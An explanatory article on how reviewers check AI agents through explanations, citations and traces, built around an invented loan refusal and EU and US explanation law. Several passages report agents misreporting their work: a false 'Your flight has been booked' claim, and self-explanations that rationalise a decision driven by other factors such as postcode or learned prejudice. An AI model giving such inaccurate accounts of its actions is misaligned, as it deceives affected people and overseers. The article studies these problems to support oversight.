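# Decision explanations, source citations and tool-use traces: how people check what an AI agent did and why

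## What an AI agent leaves for a reviewer

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are ordinary software such as a database search, a calculator, an online form or outgoing email. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and process applications, so a reviewer has to judge work that nobody watched. The reviewer may be the person a decision affects, the supervisor responsible for it, an outside auditor, a regulator, or the developer who has to fix the system when it fails.

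An agent can leave a reviewer three kinds of record. A decision explanation is a statement of why the agent made a particular decision. A source citation points from a claim in the agent's output to the document or passage that supposedly supports it. A trace lists the run's tool calls, their inputs and results, and the messages in between, in time order. Reviewers use these records to answer different questions, and confusing them can make a reviewer confident about something nobody has checked.

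### How a run proceeds

Definitions of an agent differ, mostly over how much independence the word implies. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy states, counts as an AI agent any system that can sense its surroundings and act on them somewhat independently, using tools where a goal requires it and adjusting as its inputs change. The AI company Anthropic used a narrower definition in *Building effective agents* (December 2024). It defined an agent as a system in which the model directs the process and picks the tools, and used "workflow" for one in which the model fills in steps along a path that developers have coded. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a test they could apply to catalogue 30 prominent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Their criteria included making at least three tool calls without human direction and being able to change something in the outside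 world.

Anyone with access to a workflow's code can read its sequence of steps before the first case arrives. An agent works out its sequence during the run, so a reviewer can find it afterwards only in the record of that run.

A run starts with a goal from a person or another program. The model usually writes a plan, which may be detailed or only a sentence or two. The plan is part of its reasoning text, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, which researchers also call chain of thought. The model then writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments (the values the tool should work on). The model can't execute anything by itself, so surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads that result along with everything that came before and produces the next step, which may be another call, a new plan, a question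 for a human, or the final output. The loop ends when the model finishes the task or hits a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey of the field, put the loop into two expressions:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ← Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write an agent's whole run as a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …). Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, including its working memory and whatever it has retrieved so far. The action aₜ may be a tool call, and oₜ is what the agent observes in return. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each action it could take from that state. The researchers argue that the whole trajectory needs explaining, because an agent can fail through a chain of steps that each looked reasonable.

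Software can log every action and observation, and any part of the state that exists as text. It can't log the policy π, which is in the model's numerical parameters. So a trace shows which step the agent took, but not how likely it was to take another or what caused the choice. And because the model samples its action from a distribution, a second run from the same starting point may go differently.

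Even a small job leaves a long record. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's logging dashboard, calls each recorded step a span, which is an entry for one operation with its start, end, inputs and outputs. The guide describes a real run in which a main agent handed parts of a task to two others. The run lasted 1 minute 37 seconds and left 24 spans: 3 for the agents themselves, 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls. The models processed 252,468 tokens (fragments of words). A conscientious reviewer could read all of that for one case, but hardly for every case in a working day.

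### A refused loan

An invented case shows what the records look like from the outside. A lender uses an agent to decide on loan applications, which makes the lender the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the provider that built it. An applicant in the European Union asks for a loan that would cost €250 a month. The agent refuses, and the applicant receives this message:

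> We cannot approve your application. With the new loan, your monthly debt payments would be €1,400 (€1,150 existing, €250 new). That is 43.75% of your income of €3,200 and exceeds our limit of 40% (Credit Policy, clause 4.2).

The explanation given to the applicant is that the payments would take up too large a share of income. The citation names a clause of the lender's policy but does not reproduce it. The lender also keeps a trace of the run, which the applicant knows about but cannot access.

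The message is internally consistent, and anyone can check its arithmetic. The two payments add up to €1,400, and dividing that by the €3,200 income gives 0.4375. A 40% limit on that income allows €1,280 a month, so the new loan would put the total €120 over.

A correct sum still leaves three doubts. The agent may have used a wrong figure for income, and only the trace can show where the €3,200 came from. Clause 4.2 may set a different rule, which the applicant can find out only by following the citation and reading the clause. Something else may also have led the agent to refuse, with the model producing the ratio afterwards as a respectable reason. This last doubt concerns the explanation itself and is the hardest to remove.

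### What each record can answer

An explanation gives reasons for a decision. Sometimes a separate program or a caseworker writes it, but often the model does, as in the loan message, and it is then called a self-explanation. A layperson can argue with it, which is a great strength. But the model composes it in the same way as any other text, so the fact that it reads well is no evidence that it describes the decision accurately. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) measured several kinds of self-explanation and found that their reliability depended heavily on the model and the dataset. It concluded that they cannot generally be trusted. The models in that study are now old, but the concern remains, partly because asking a model to explain a prediction may influence the prediction, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The reviewer may therefore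 be looking at a decision that would have been different if nobody had asked for an explanation.

A citation only identifies the source given for a claim. It is probably the easiest record to check, because the reviewer needs the document but no access to the system. The reviewer looks for citation support, meaning that the cited passage, read by itself, backs the claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, lists this check for research agents alongside two others, whether the sources are authoritative and whether the answer covers the key facts. If the applicant opens clause 4.2 and finds a 40% limit there, the claim about the limit has support, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether the agent consulted the clause before refusing, or whether clause 4.3 makes an exception.

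A trace records what the agent did. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* recommends starting from the trace when a developer wants to know whether the agent picked the right tool or violated an instruction. Neither an explanation nor a citation can settle those questions. Some entries in a trace are better evidence than others. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books flights may write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a run when the airline's database contains no reservation. The closing message is only a claim, while the recorded result of the booking call is better evidence, and the database is better still.

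Reasoning text needs the same caution. It is another explanation, but it often appears inside a trace, between tool calls, so reviewers can mistake it for part of the factual record. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that it is self-reported and can differ from what drove the behaviour, especially where tool results or memory updates largely determine what happens next. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the call that followed it and flagging any mismatch.

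| Record | Who writes it | What it exposes | What it cannot show | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision explanation | The model (a self-explanation), a separate program, or a person working from the file | The stated reasons, in a form that a layperson can dispute | Whether those reasons produced the decision | It reads well, and the reader takes that for accuracy |
| Source citation | The model as it writes, or software that matches passages to claims afterwards | A document or passage that the reviewer can open | Whether the passage influenced the output, and whether another passage contradicts it | The passage exists but does not back the claim, and few readers open it |
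| Trace | The harness, which logs each step; any reasoning text in the log comes from the model | Tool calls, arguments, results, their order and timing | Why the model chose a step, and anything that nobody set the software to log | A long log looks complete, and a call that ran without an error looks like a call that asked for the right thing |

Researchers describe the problem in the first row by distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and argues for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. An explanation is plausible if it is convincing, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that this holds regardless of whether the model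 was right or the explanation faithful. An explanation can have either property without the other; a true account of a strange decision, for example, may convince nobody. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for friendly interfaces pushes developers towards plausible explanations, possibly at the expense of faithful ones. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, because each available test rests on its own assumptions and the results vary across tasks and models. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computation, has so far mostly studied a single step of inference at a time, and its findings are for specialists. People can read explanations, citations and traces without examining the model's internals, but none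 of these records is a readout of what the model computed.

Whether a reviewer can see any of this depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 30 agents as of the end of 2025. Ten offered detailed traces of actions and visible reasoning text. Six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed record of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. The researchers did not test the agents, so some products may record more than their makers advertise. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the kind a lender would presumably buy, the documentation left it unclear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

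### Who reviews, and what each reviewer needs

An applicant refused a loan needs a plain-language reason specific to their application and a way to contest it. Several laws require something similar. A supervisor at the lender needs to see the decision before it takes effect, in a form short enough to review across dozens of cases but detailed enough to spot unusual ones. Developers want the full trace, error messages, and the exact text in the model's context at each step. An auditor needs a trace that links the outcome to the decision and that a third party can reproduce, with some proof that nobody has edited it. A regulator looks across cases and firms, and so wants documentation, incident records and evidence of compliance in a standard format.

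This roughly follows Raza and colleagues, with one adjustment. Their five groups are end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. Supervisors have no group of their own, and the loan applicant fits badly into any of them. The applicant is not an end user, because the lender used the agent. Third parties in this scheme get aggregate information about the system and a route of appeal, which is of limited help to a person who wants to know about one refusal. The survey's main design proposal, to keep one underlying trace and derive a different view of it for each audience, is reasonable. Raza and colleagues have not tested it on real reviewers and leave such studies to future work. A person or a model would also have to write the applicant's summary, which can misreport the trace just as an explanation can misreport a decision.

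People who build AI agents disagree about what they should give a reviewer. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company, eight in technical roles and five in roles such as product management and design. All had built at least a prototype in which several agents work together. The researchers asked directly about transparency in only one question, but participants kept raising it in answers to other questions and meant something different by it almost every time.

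One participant wanted open code and a package that would let outsiders reproduce the results. Another wanted products to come with a statement of what they cannot do. A third thought it was too early for transparency towards users and wanted developers to see the inner workings first. A fourth saw transparency as a matter of interface design and suggested showing conversations between agents as a group chat that the user can scroll through. A fifth, concerned with compliance, wanted to trace how an answer was produced and which data went into it. A sixth asked for tools to measure bias in the output, which would require no account of the process. Two participants described something close to a trace. One listed what it should contain, starting with what information the agents fetched, how they picked a tool, and their reasons for both. The other, who had evidently read some of these logs,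 complained that the agents "talk a lot", which makes it hard to follow what is going on.

A log can show what an agent fetched and which tool it chose, but not why it did either. The reasons have to come from an explanation, which may be inaccurate. A person who expects an audit log to provide both will probably accept reasoning text as fact.

Naik and colleagues sort the answers into transparency for developers, for users and for governance, and note that these can conflict. Detail that helps a developer may overwhelm a user, and a summary that suits the user may leave out what an auditor needs. The sample is small and comes from a single company, and the interviews record perceptions without measuring how transparent any system was. More important for the loan case, the study interviewed only builders and no refused applicants, so its answers about users and auditors reflect what builders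 suppose those people want.

The "catch-22" of the title comes from a participant who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust but doubted that it wins the first customers, who want proof that the system works at all. Another participant said developers start to think about transparency "when things don't go as expected". That delay is perhaps tolerable for explanations and citations, since somebody can still write a new explanation or look up a clause months later, though doing so may be less useful by then. But a trace has to be recorded during the run. If the lender did not record which income figure the agent requested and what came back, rerunning the application later produces a trace of the new run and does not recover the one that led to the refusal.

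## Which explanation the law requires for an automated decision

The applicant in the loan case cannot see the trace, so what they learn about the refusal depends on what the lender has to tell them. In the European Union, the main duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data there. The EU's AI Act adds a narrower duty. Under either law, a deployer has to work out whether the rules cover the decision, who may ask about it, how soon an answer is due, and what the answer must contain.

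### Decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view, and to contest the decision.

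The hardest part of applying Article 22 is deciding whether a decision was "solely" automated. If the agent sends out the refusal by itself, the article plainly applies. If a supervisor at the lender clicks to approve each refusal, it depends on what the supervisor does. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture, which means that the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and looks at the relevant data. Article 22 therefore still applies if the supervisor approves a refusal every minute without opening the file, but probably doesn't if the supervisor reads the file and sometimes overrules the agent. Many lenders will fall between these two cases, and they would have to show what their supervisors actually did.

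In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court rejected this argument because it would have left the person unable to get an explanation from either company, since the bank does not know how the score was produced and the agency, which does know, would not have to explain it. By the same reasoning, a lender probably gains little by calling its AI agent's output a recommendation if staff almost always follow it.

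### What the person can ask for, and when

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to give some information without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when it collects data from the person, as the lender does with the application form, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit register. In both cases it must disclose that it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the decisions' significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words for the information a person can request. The organisation normally has one month to answer, and can take two more for a complex request if it tells the person about the delay within the first month.

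So the lender should have told the applicant about the agent on the application form or earlier. After the refusal, the applicant can send an access request. These articles do not require the lender to volunteer reasons with the refusal, although credit law has its own rules on that.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounted to a right to have a particular decision explained. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that it did not. The regulation mentions obtaining an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and can guide interpretation but cannot create a duty. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists rights to human intervention, to comment and to contest the decision,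 but not a right to an explanation.

They also distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, so they can only concern the system. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it also covers only what can be explained in advance. On this reading, the applicant could learn that the lender's agent considers income and debts, but not why it refused this loan.

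In their reply, *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) read "meaningful" as meaningful to the person concerned, who usually has no technical training. They held that the information has to be good enough for that person to use their other rights. They also doubted that the two kinds of account can be separated so neatly. If a system always turns the same inputs into the same output, anyone who fully understands the system and knows the inputs can work out why it produced a given result.

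That last point is weaker for an agent, because two runs on the same application can differ. Even a perfect description of the system would not show what happened in the run that produced the decision. The distinction between system and decision therefore matters a good deal for agents, whichever side was right about older scoring models.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic involved in the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy.

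In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court decided in CK's favour because the agency had not given her enough information to understand how it arrived at her score. It had told her a score and added that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. CK applied to the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, and the city refused on the ground that the agency had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

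The Vienna court also noticed that the information CK had received described her credit standing as very good, even though the profiling behind the refusal indicated that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The agency had apparently given her a readable account that did not match the decision.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The court relied on the article's purpose and recital 71, reasoning that people cannot properly comment on a decision or contest it if they do not understand what led to it. The organisation must therefore explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to tell which of their data were used in the decision, and the organisation must provide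 the explanation even if the processing is complex.

The judges held that neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result, and left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough in this case. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A short one could tell the loan applicant that, with the other figures unchanged, the application would have met the 40% limit with an income of €3,500, with existing payments of €1,030, or with a new loan costing €130 a month instead of €250.

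This means the deployer of an agent cannot answer an access request by simply exporting the trace, though that would be the most convenient response. The Court was not writing about agents, but a trace containing dozens of spans with their arguments and results is a very clear case of describing every step. The lender has to write an explanation, and needs the trace to do so.

The words "actually applied" set an even stricter requirement, close to what researchers mean by a faithful explanation. The lender can't assume that a model's fluent account of its own refusal meets it. If the agent refused because of the applicant's postcode and worked out the debt ratio afterwards, the explanation is false even though the three figures above are correct.

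An applicant is entitled to a true explanation, but not to everything they would need to prove it false. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to determine that it is accurate, and the CJEU answered only part of this question. CK could check her personal data under the opening words of Article 15, which give people access to the data itself, and the agency had to explain why the "actual" profile differed from the one it had sent her. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or give CK a right to other people's scores.

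Access to the data still helps with the simplest kind of error, a wrong figure. The loan applicant can demand the income and debt figures that the lender holds and compare them with their own payslips. Article 15 also entitles them to any available information about the source of data that the lender did not collect from them. This information is more useful if the lender recorded where the agent found each figure.

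#### When the organisation claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could keep its method secret. Austrian law supported this by excluding access, as a rule, wherever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU found that this blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can limit what the person receives but should not withhold everything.

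After this judgment, a lender that wants to protect its credit policy or its instructions to the agent can ask for protection, but it cannot decide on its own to withhold them. The procedure also lets someone other than the applicant compare the explanation with the underlying material, but only if the applicant files a complaint or a lawsuit.

The judgment gives less guidance on material that the lender has never had. A company that rents a language model from a provider usually cannot inspect its parameters, so it cannot hand them to the authority. The Court said that complexity does not relieve an organisation of its duty, and choosing to rent a model presumably should not either.

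### The Dutch authority on language models

The Dutch data protection authority has tried to turn these principles into instructions in a 31-page draft on the right to an explanation, published in April 2026 and open for comment until 26 May. The draft is not binding, but it covers language models directly, which the Court did not have to do.

The Dutch data protection authority distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The general explanation covers the whole decision process, including every category of data that may play a part and how heavily the factors weigh overall. The organisation should offer it unprompted, usually before the decision. The specific explanation covers one person's case, and the organisation must provide it on request. It includes the data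 used as factors, the weight each had in that decision, the steps the algorithm took with any intermediate scores, and the link between the data and the outcome.

Much of that could easily turn into the detailed description that the CJEU ruled out. The authority's answer is to present it in layers, so that the person first sees the decision, its consequences, their rights and the data that mattered most, and can then click through to the rest. The draft also relies on an Amsterdam court ruling that "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports one of the draft's examples of bad practice, which attributes a loan refusal to a high score for a variable identified only by a code. The message in the invented loan case would do well on clarity because it names the figures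 and the rule without hedging. It may still be incomplete, since a specific explanation would also have to mention anything else that contributed to the refusal.

How much an organisation can explain depends on its model, and the authority arranges models along a range from insightful to opaque. At the insightful end are small sets of rules, small decision trees and simple regressions. The draft's example is a formula for house prices in Groningen:

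price = €100,000 + €5,000 × floor area in square metres

Anyone can follow a model that calculates a price from floor area alone, because each extra square metre adds the same amount. Larger rule sets and regressions with many variables are harder to follow, but extra techniques can make them, and sometimes neural networks, at least partly transparent. The draft discusses two kinds of technique, feature attribution, which assigns each factor a share of the responsibility for the result, and counterfactual explanations. It expresses doubt about both. According to PPC Land, it cites a study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so the organisation may have to add context.

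For the most opaque models, the authority considers no explanation technique good enough. It does not rule out their use, but an organisation that wants to use one for automated decisions, such as a lender, must establish before deployment, rather than after the first complaint, whether it will be able to explain those decisions.

The authority also does not accept a language model's own account of its decision as an explanation under the GDPR, because the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. For example, a model asked for the square root of 9 will answer 3, and if asked why, it may reply that 3 times 3 is 9. This reply correctly justifies the answer but does not describe how the system reached it.

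The explanation in the example is true but irrelevant. The claim that language models "cannot explain themselves" is perhaps too strong, since the 2024 study of self-explanations mentioned earlier found that they are unreliable, not that they are always wrong. This matters less in law because the lender has to describe what was actually applied to this applicant, and it cannot establish that from self-explanations being accurate for some models on some tasks.

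The draft gives the lender a strong reason to keep the decisive step out of the language model. The agent could collect the payslips and debt figures and pass them to an ordinary program, which divides debt by income and refuses the application if the result exceeds 40%. Because that rule is at the insightful end of the range, the lender can explain the decision without speculating about the model. The lender would still have to account for how the agent obtained the figures. If the model instead reads the whole file and writes "refused", the decision is much harder to explain, even if it is sensible.

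### A pending change to Article 22

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government warned that some of the amendments go beyond simplification and threaten core principles of data protection.

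The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Council's position would lighten the duty to provide information in low-risk situations and clarify when an organisation may treat a request as excessive, for instance when someone files large numbers of near-identical requests only to cause harm. A single request about a refused loan is very different from that example. Negotiations with the European Parliament start once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

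### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation is weakest where a human makes the decision but relies on an AI system. Article 86 of the AI Act addresses that situation. Its wording appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A person can request an explanation if a deployer based a decision on output from one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

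The lender, as the deployer, must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

If a caseworker at the lender carefully considers the agent's recommendation and then signs the refusal, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply, because a human made the decision. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the lender would have to tell the applicant what the agent did (for example, that it retrieved the income figure, calculated the ratio and drafted the letter) and what the caseworker then weighed. A trace is good evidence of what the agent did, but somebody has to ask the caseworker what they weighed, preferably while they still remember the file. The Act does not define "main elements", so it is open to argument whether a deployer must say what caused the agent's recommendation or only what the recommendation was.

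Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. If the agent refuses the loan on its own, the applicant's request for an explanation falls under the GDPR.

Judging by the dates alone, people have had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law separate from the proposal on the GDPR, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The preamble to the Official Journal version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms this. Article 86 is in a later chapter, under remedies, and the amendments do not change it. A reader could easily assume that it was postponed too, because summaries such as *Digital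 Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, give 2 December 2027 as the day when the obligations for Annex III systems begin.

There is reason to doubt that a credit applicant can use Article 86. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Article 6, which is in one of the postponed sections. The list in Annex III does not settle the matter, though the applicant's lawyer might argue that anyone can check whether credit assessment is on it, because Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk.

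The second, stronger reason is that the amended Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed rules begin in December 2027, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Any system a lender uses today was in service before then. Read literally, this means that Article 86 does not yet bind the lender, and it might not in 2028 either if the system stays as it is. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption applies to a type and model of system, so further copies of an old design can also benefit. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

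A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The preamble justifies it by the time providers need to prepare, and refers to requirements and certification, which concern how a system is built more than how a lender answers an applicant's letter. Agents also change often, and lawyers will probably argue over whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change in design. For now, an applicant writing to a private lender would do better to rely on Article 15 of the GDPR and mention Article 86 as a second ground.

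### Rules outside the European Union

Other legislatures also require explanations, but they differ in how much human involvement exempts a decision. Quebec's law, like the GDPR, covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing. The UK test is now whether there was meaningful human involvement, and California's is whether the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a lender with customers in several of these places, the same click by a supervisor therefore has different legal consequences in each.

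| Place and law | Date | What the person affected can expect |
|---|---|---|
| California, regulations on automated decision-making technology | Compliance from 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, an opt-out with exceptions, and on request the logic applied to their data and how the business used the output |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Protections under a separate state law on automated decisions, though a court order limits enforcement |
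| Connecticut, Data Privacy Act as amended in 2025 | 1 July 2026 | An opt-out from profiling for significant automated decisions and, where feasible, the reason for the result and a review of the data |
| United Kingdom, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 2026 | Information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest it; organisations have wider freedom to automate than under the GDPR |
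| Quebec, private-sector privacy act | 22 September 2023 | Notice no later than the decision and, on request, the data used and the reasons and principal factors |
| Australia, Privacy Act as amended in 2024 | 10 December 2026 | A description in the privacy policy of the kinds of data and decisions involved, with no right to have an individual decision explained |

Quebec's rule is the most useful of these to someone who wants to know about a particular refusal, and Australia's is the least useful, because an Australian lender could comply fully without telling applicants anything about their own case.

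### Whether the right helps anyone

Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that such rights would do much good. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* they warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people can protect themselves if they are given information. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to do so. Many harms also fall on groups, and one person's explanation may not reveal them. They put more hope in measures that do not depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments and certification, and in organisations that act on people's behalf.

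CK's case illustrates this. She had a final court decision in her favour in October 2019, in a dispute about a phone contract. More than five years later, a landmark judgment sent the dispute back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long. In a Dutch survey of 1,480 residents, which PPC Land also reports, nearly two in five did not even know that they can ask for human intervention. The AI Act does not change much here. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and the article does not entitle the person to a new decision.

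An explanation may also give the applicant nothing to contest. If the 40% limit is lawful and the figures are right, a successful request only helps the applicant understand better why the lender refused the loan.

The best reply is that one person's request can benefit people who never made one. The Dutch draft describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. The explanation he received exposed a rule that affected every applicant, and it set off a wider debate about discrimination in credit scoring. The duty to explain also has an effect before anyone asks, because a lender that knows it may have to explain any refusal has a reason to choose a method it can explain. The impact assessments that Edwards and Veale favour are a natural place to check whether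 it has done so.

Both points are sound, but the Finnish example worked because the lender scored applicants on factors that somebody could list. An agent that had learned the same prejudice from its training data would have no such list, and if asked for its reasons, it would be far more likely to cite income and debts than the applicant's sex.

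## What credit, medicine, courts and public administration each require

The Finnish applicant learned about the rule that had excluded him only because he asked. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit, or at least how to get the reasons. Medicine, the courts and public administration have their own rules about showing the basis of a claim or decision. These rules came out of different problems, and a record that satisfies one can be useless under another.

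### Credit: the principal reasons

In 1974, when many lenders turned women down because of their sex or marital status, Congress banned such discrimination in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Two years later it extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the Act, explained the purpose of this requirement in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023): having to give reasons makes it harder for lenders to discriminate unnoticed, and applicants who know the reason can improve their finances or correct the lender's mistake.

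Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statement of reasons is sufficient only if it contains the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant that they can request them within 60 days.

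The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the principal reasons. The commentary sets no fixed number but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough and "too short a period of residence" is not required.

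An American notice can therefore be much less detailed than the explanation European law requires. In the loan case, an American lender could write "excessive obligations in relation to income" without giving any figures. It could not write only that the application failed clause 4.2 of its Credit Policy. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the passage of Regulation B stating that references to a lender's internal standards are insufficient. A separate law requires the lender to tell the applicant that a credit report influenced the decision, but that is not enough either. From either statement, the applicant would learn which document the lender used but not what in it led to the refusal.

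#### When a standard reason fails

Lenders often work from a list of standard reasons. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides a sample form with 23 of them and a space for "other". Software or an employee might pick the closest entry instead of the actual reason, which the appendix prohibits. It gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. That lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a test it did not apply.

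The 2023 circular has an example closer to what an AI system might do. A complex model refuses an applicant because of their profession, and the notice gives the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The CFPB thought this would probably break the law even if the lender believed that profession predicts income. An acceptable reason would be "type of occupation", which appears in another of the sample letters. The income reason sounds more sensible, but it would lead the applicant to try to fix the wrong problem.

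A lender also has to decide which reasons are the principal ones, since a scoring system adds up many factors and most people lose points on several. The commentary suggests picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Suppose an applicant earned 10 points for length of employment and 20 for existing debts. If people who only just passed averaged 25 and 28, the shortfalls are 15 and 8, and employment is the main reason. If all applicants averaged 14 and 30, the shortfalls are 4 and 10, and existing debts are the main reason. Either notice would comply, so the "principal reason" depends partly on which comparison the lender chooses, even when all the arithmetic is visible.

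Neither comparison works for a language model that reads a whole file and writes "refused", because it awards no points. Under the commentary, the reasons given for a decision made by judgement must be factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. That wording describes a loan officer, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to an agent. A trace would show which documents the agent opened, but many of them may have made no difference to the decision.

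When a lender combines two stages, the commentary requires the reasons for refusal to come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes a fixed 40% rule but then fails the language model stage, the lender must report the factors that counted at that stage.

#### What has changed since 2025

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender using complex algorithms for credit decisions must give specific reasons, even if it doesn't understand its own model well enough to do so. The 2023 circular states that ticking an inaccurate box on the sample form is unlawful even when the model is complicated.

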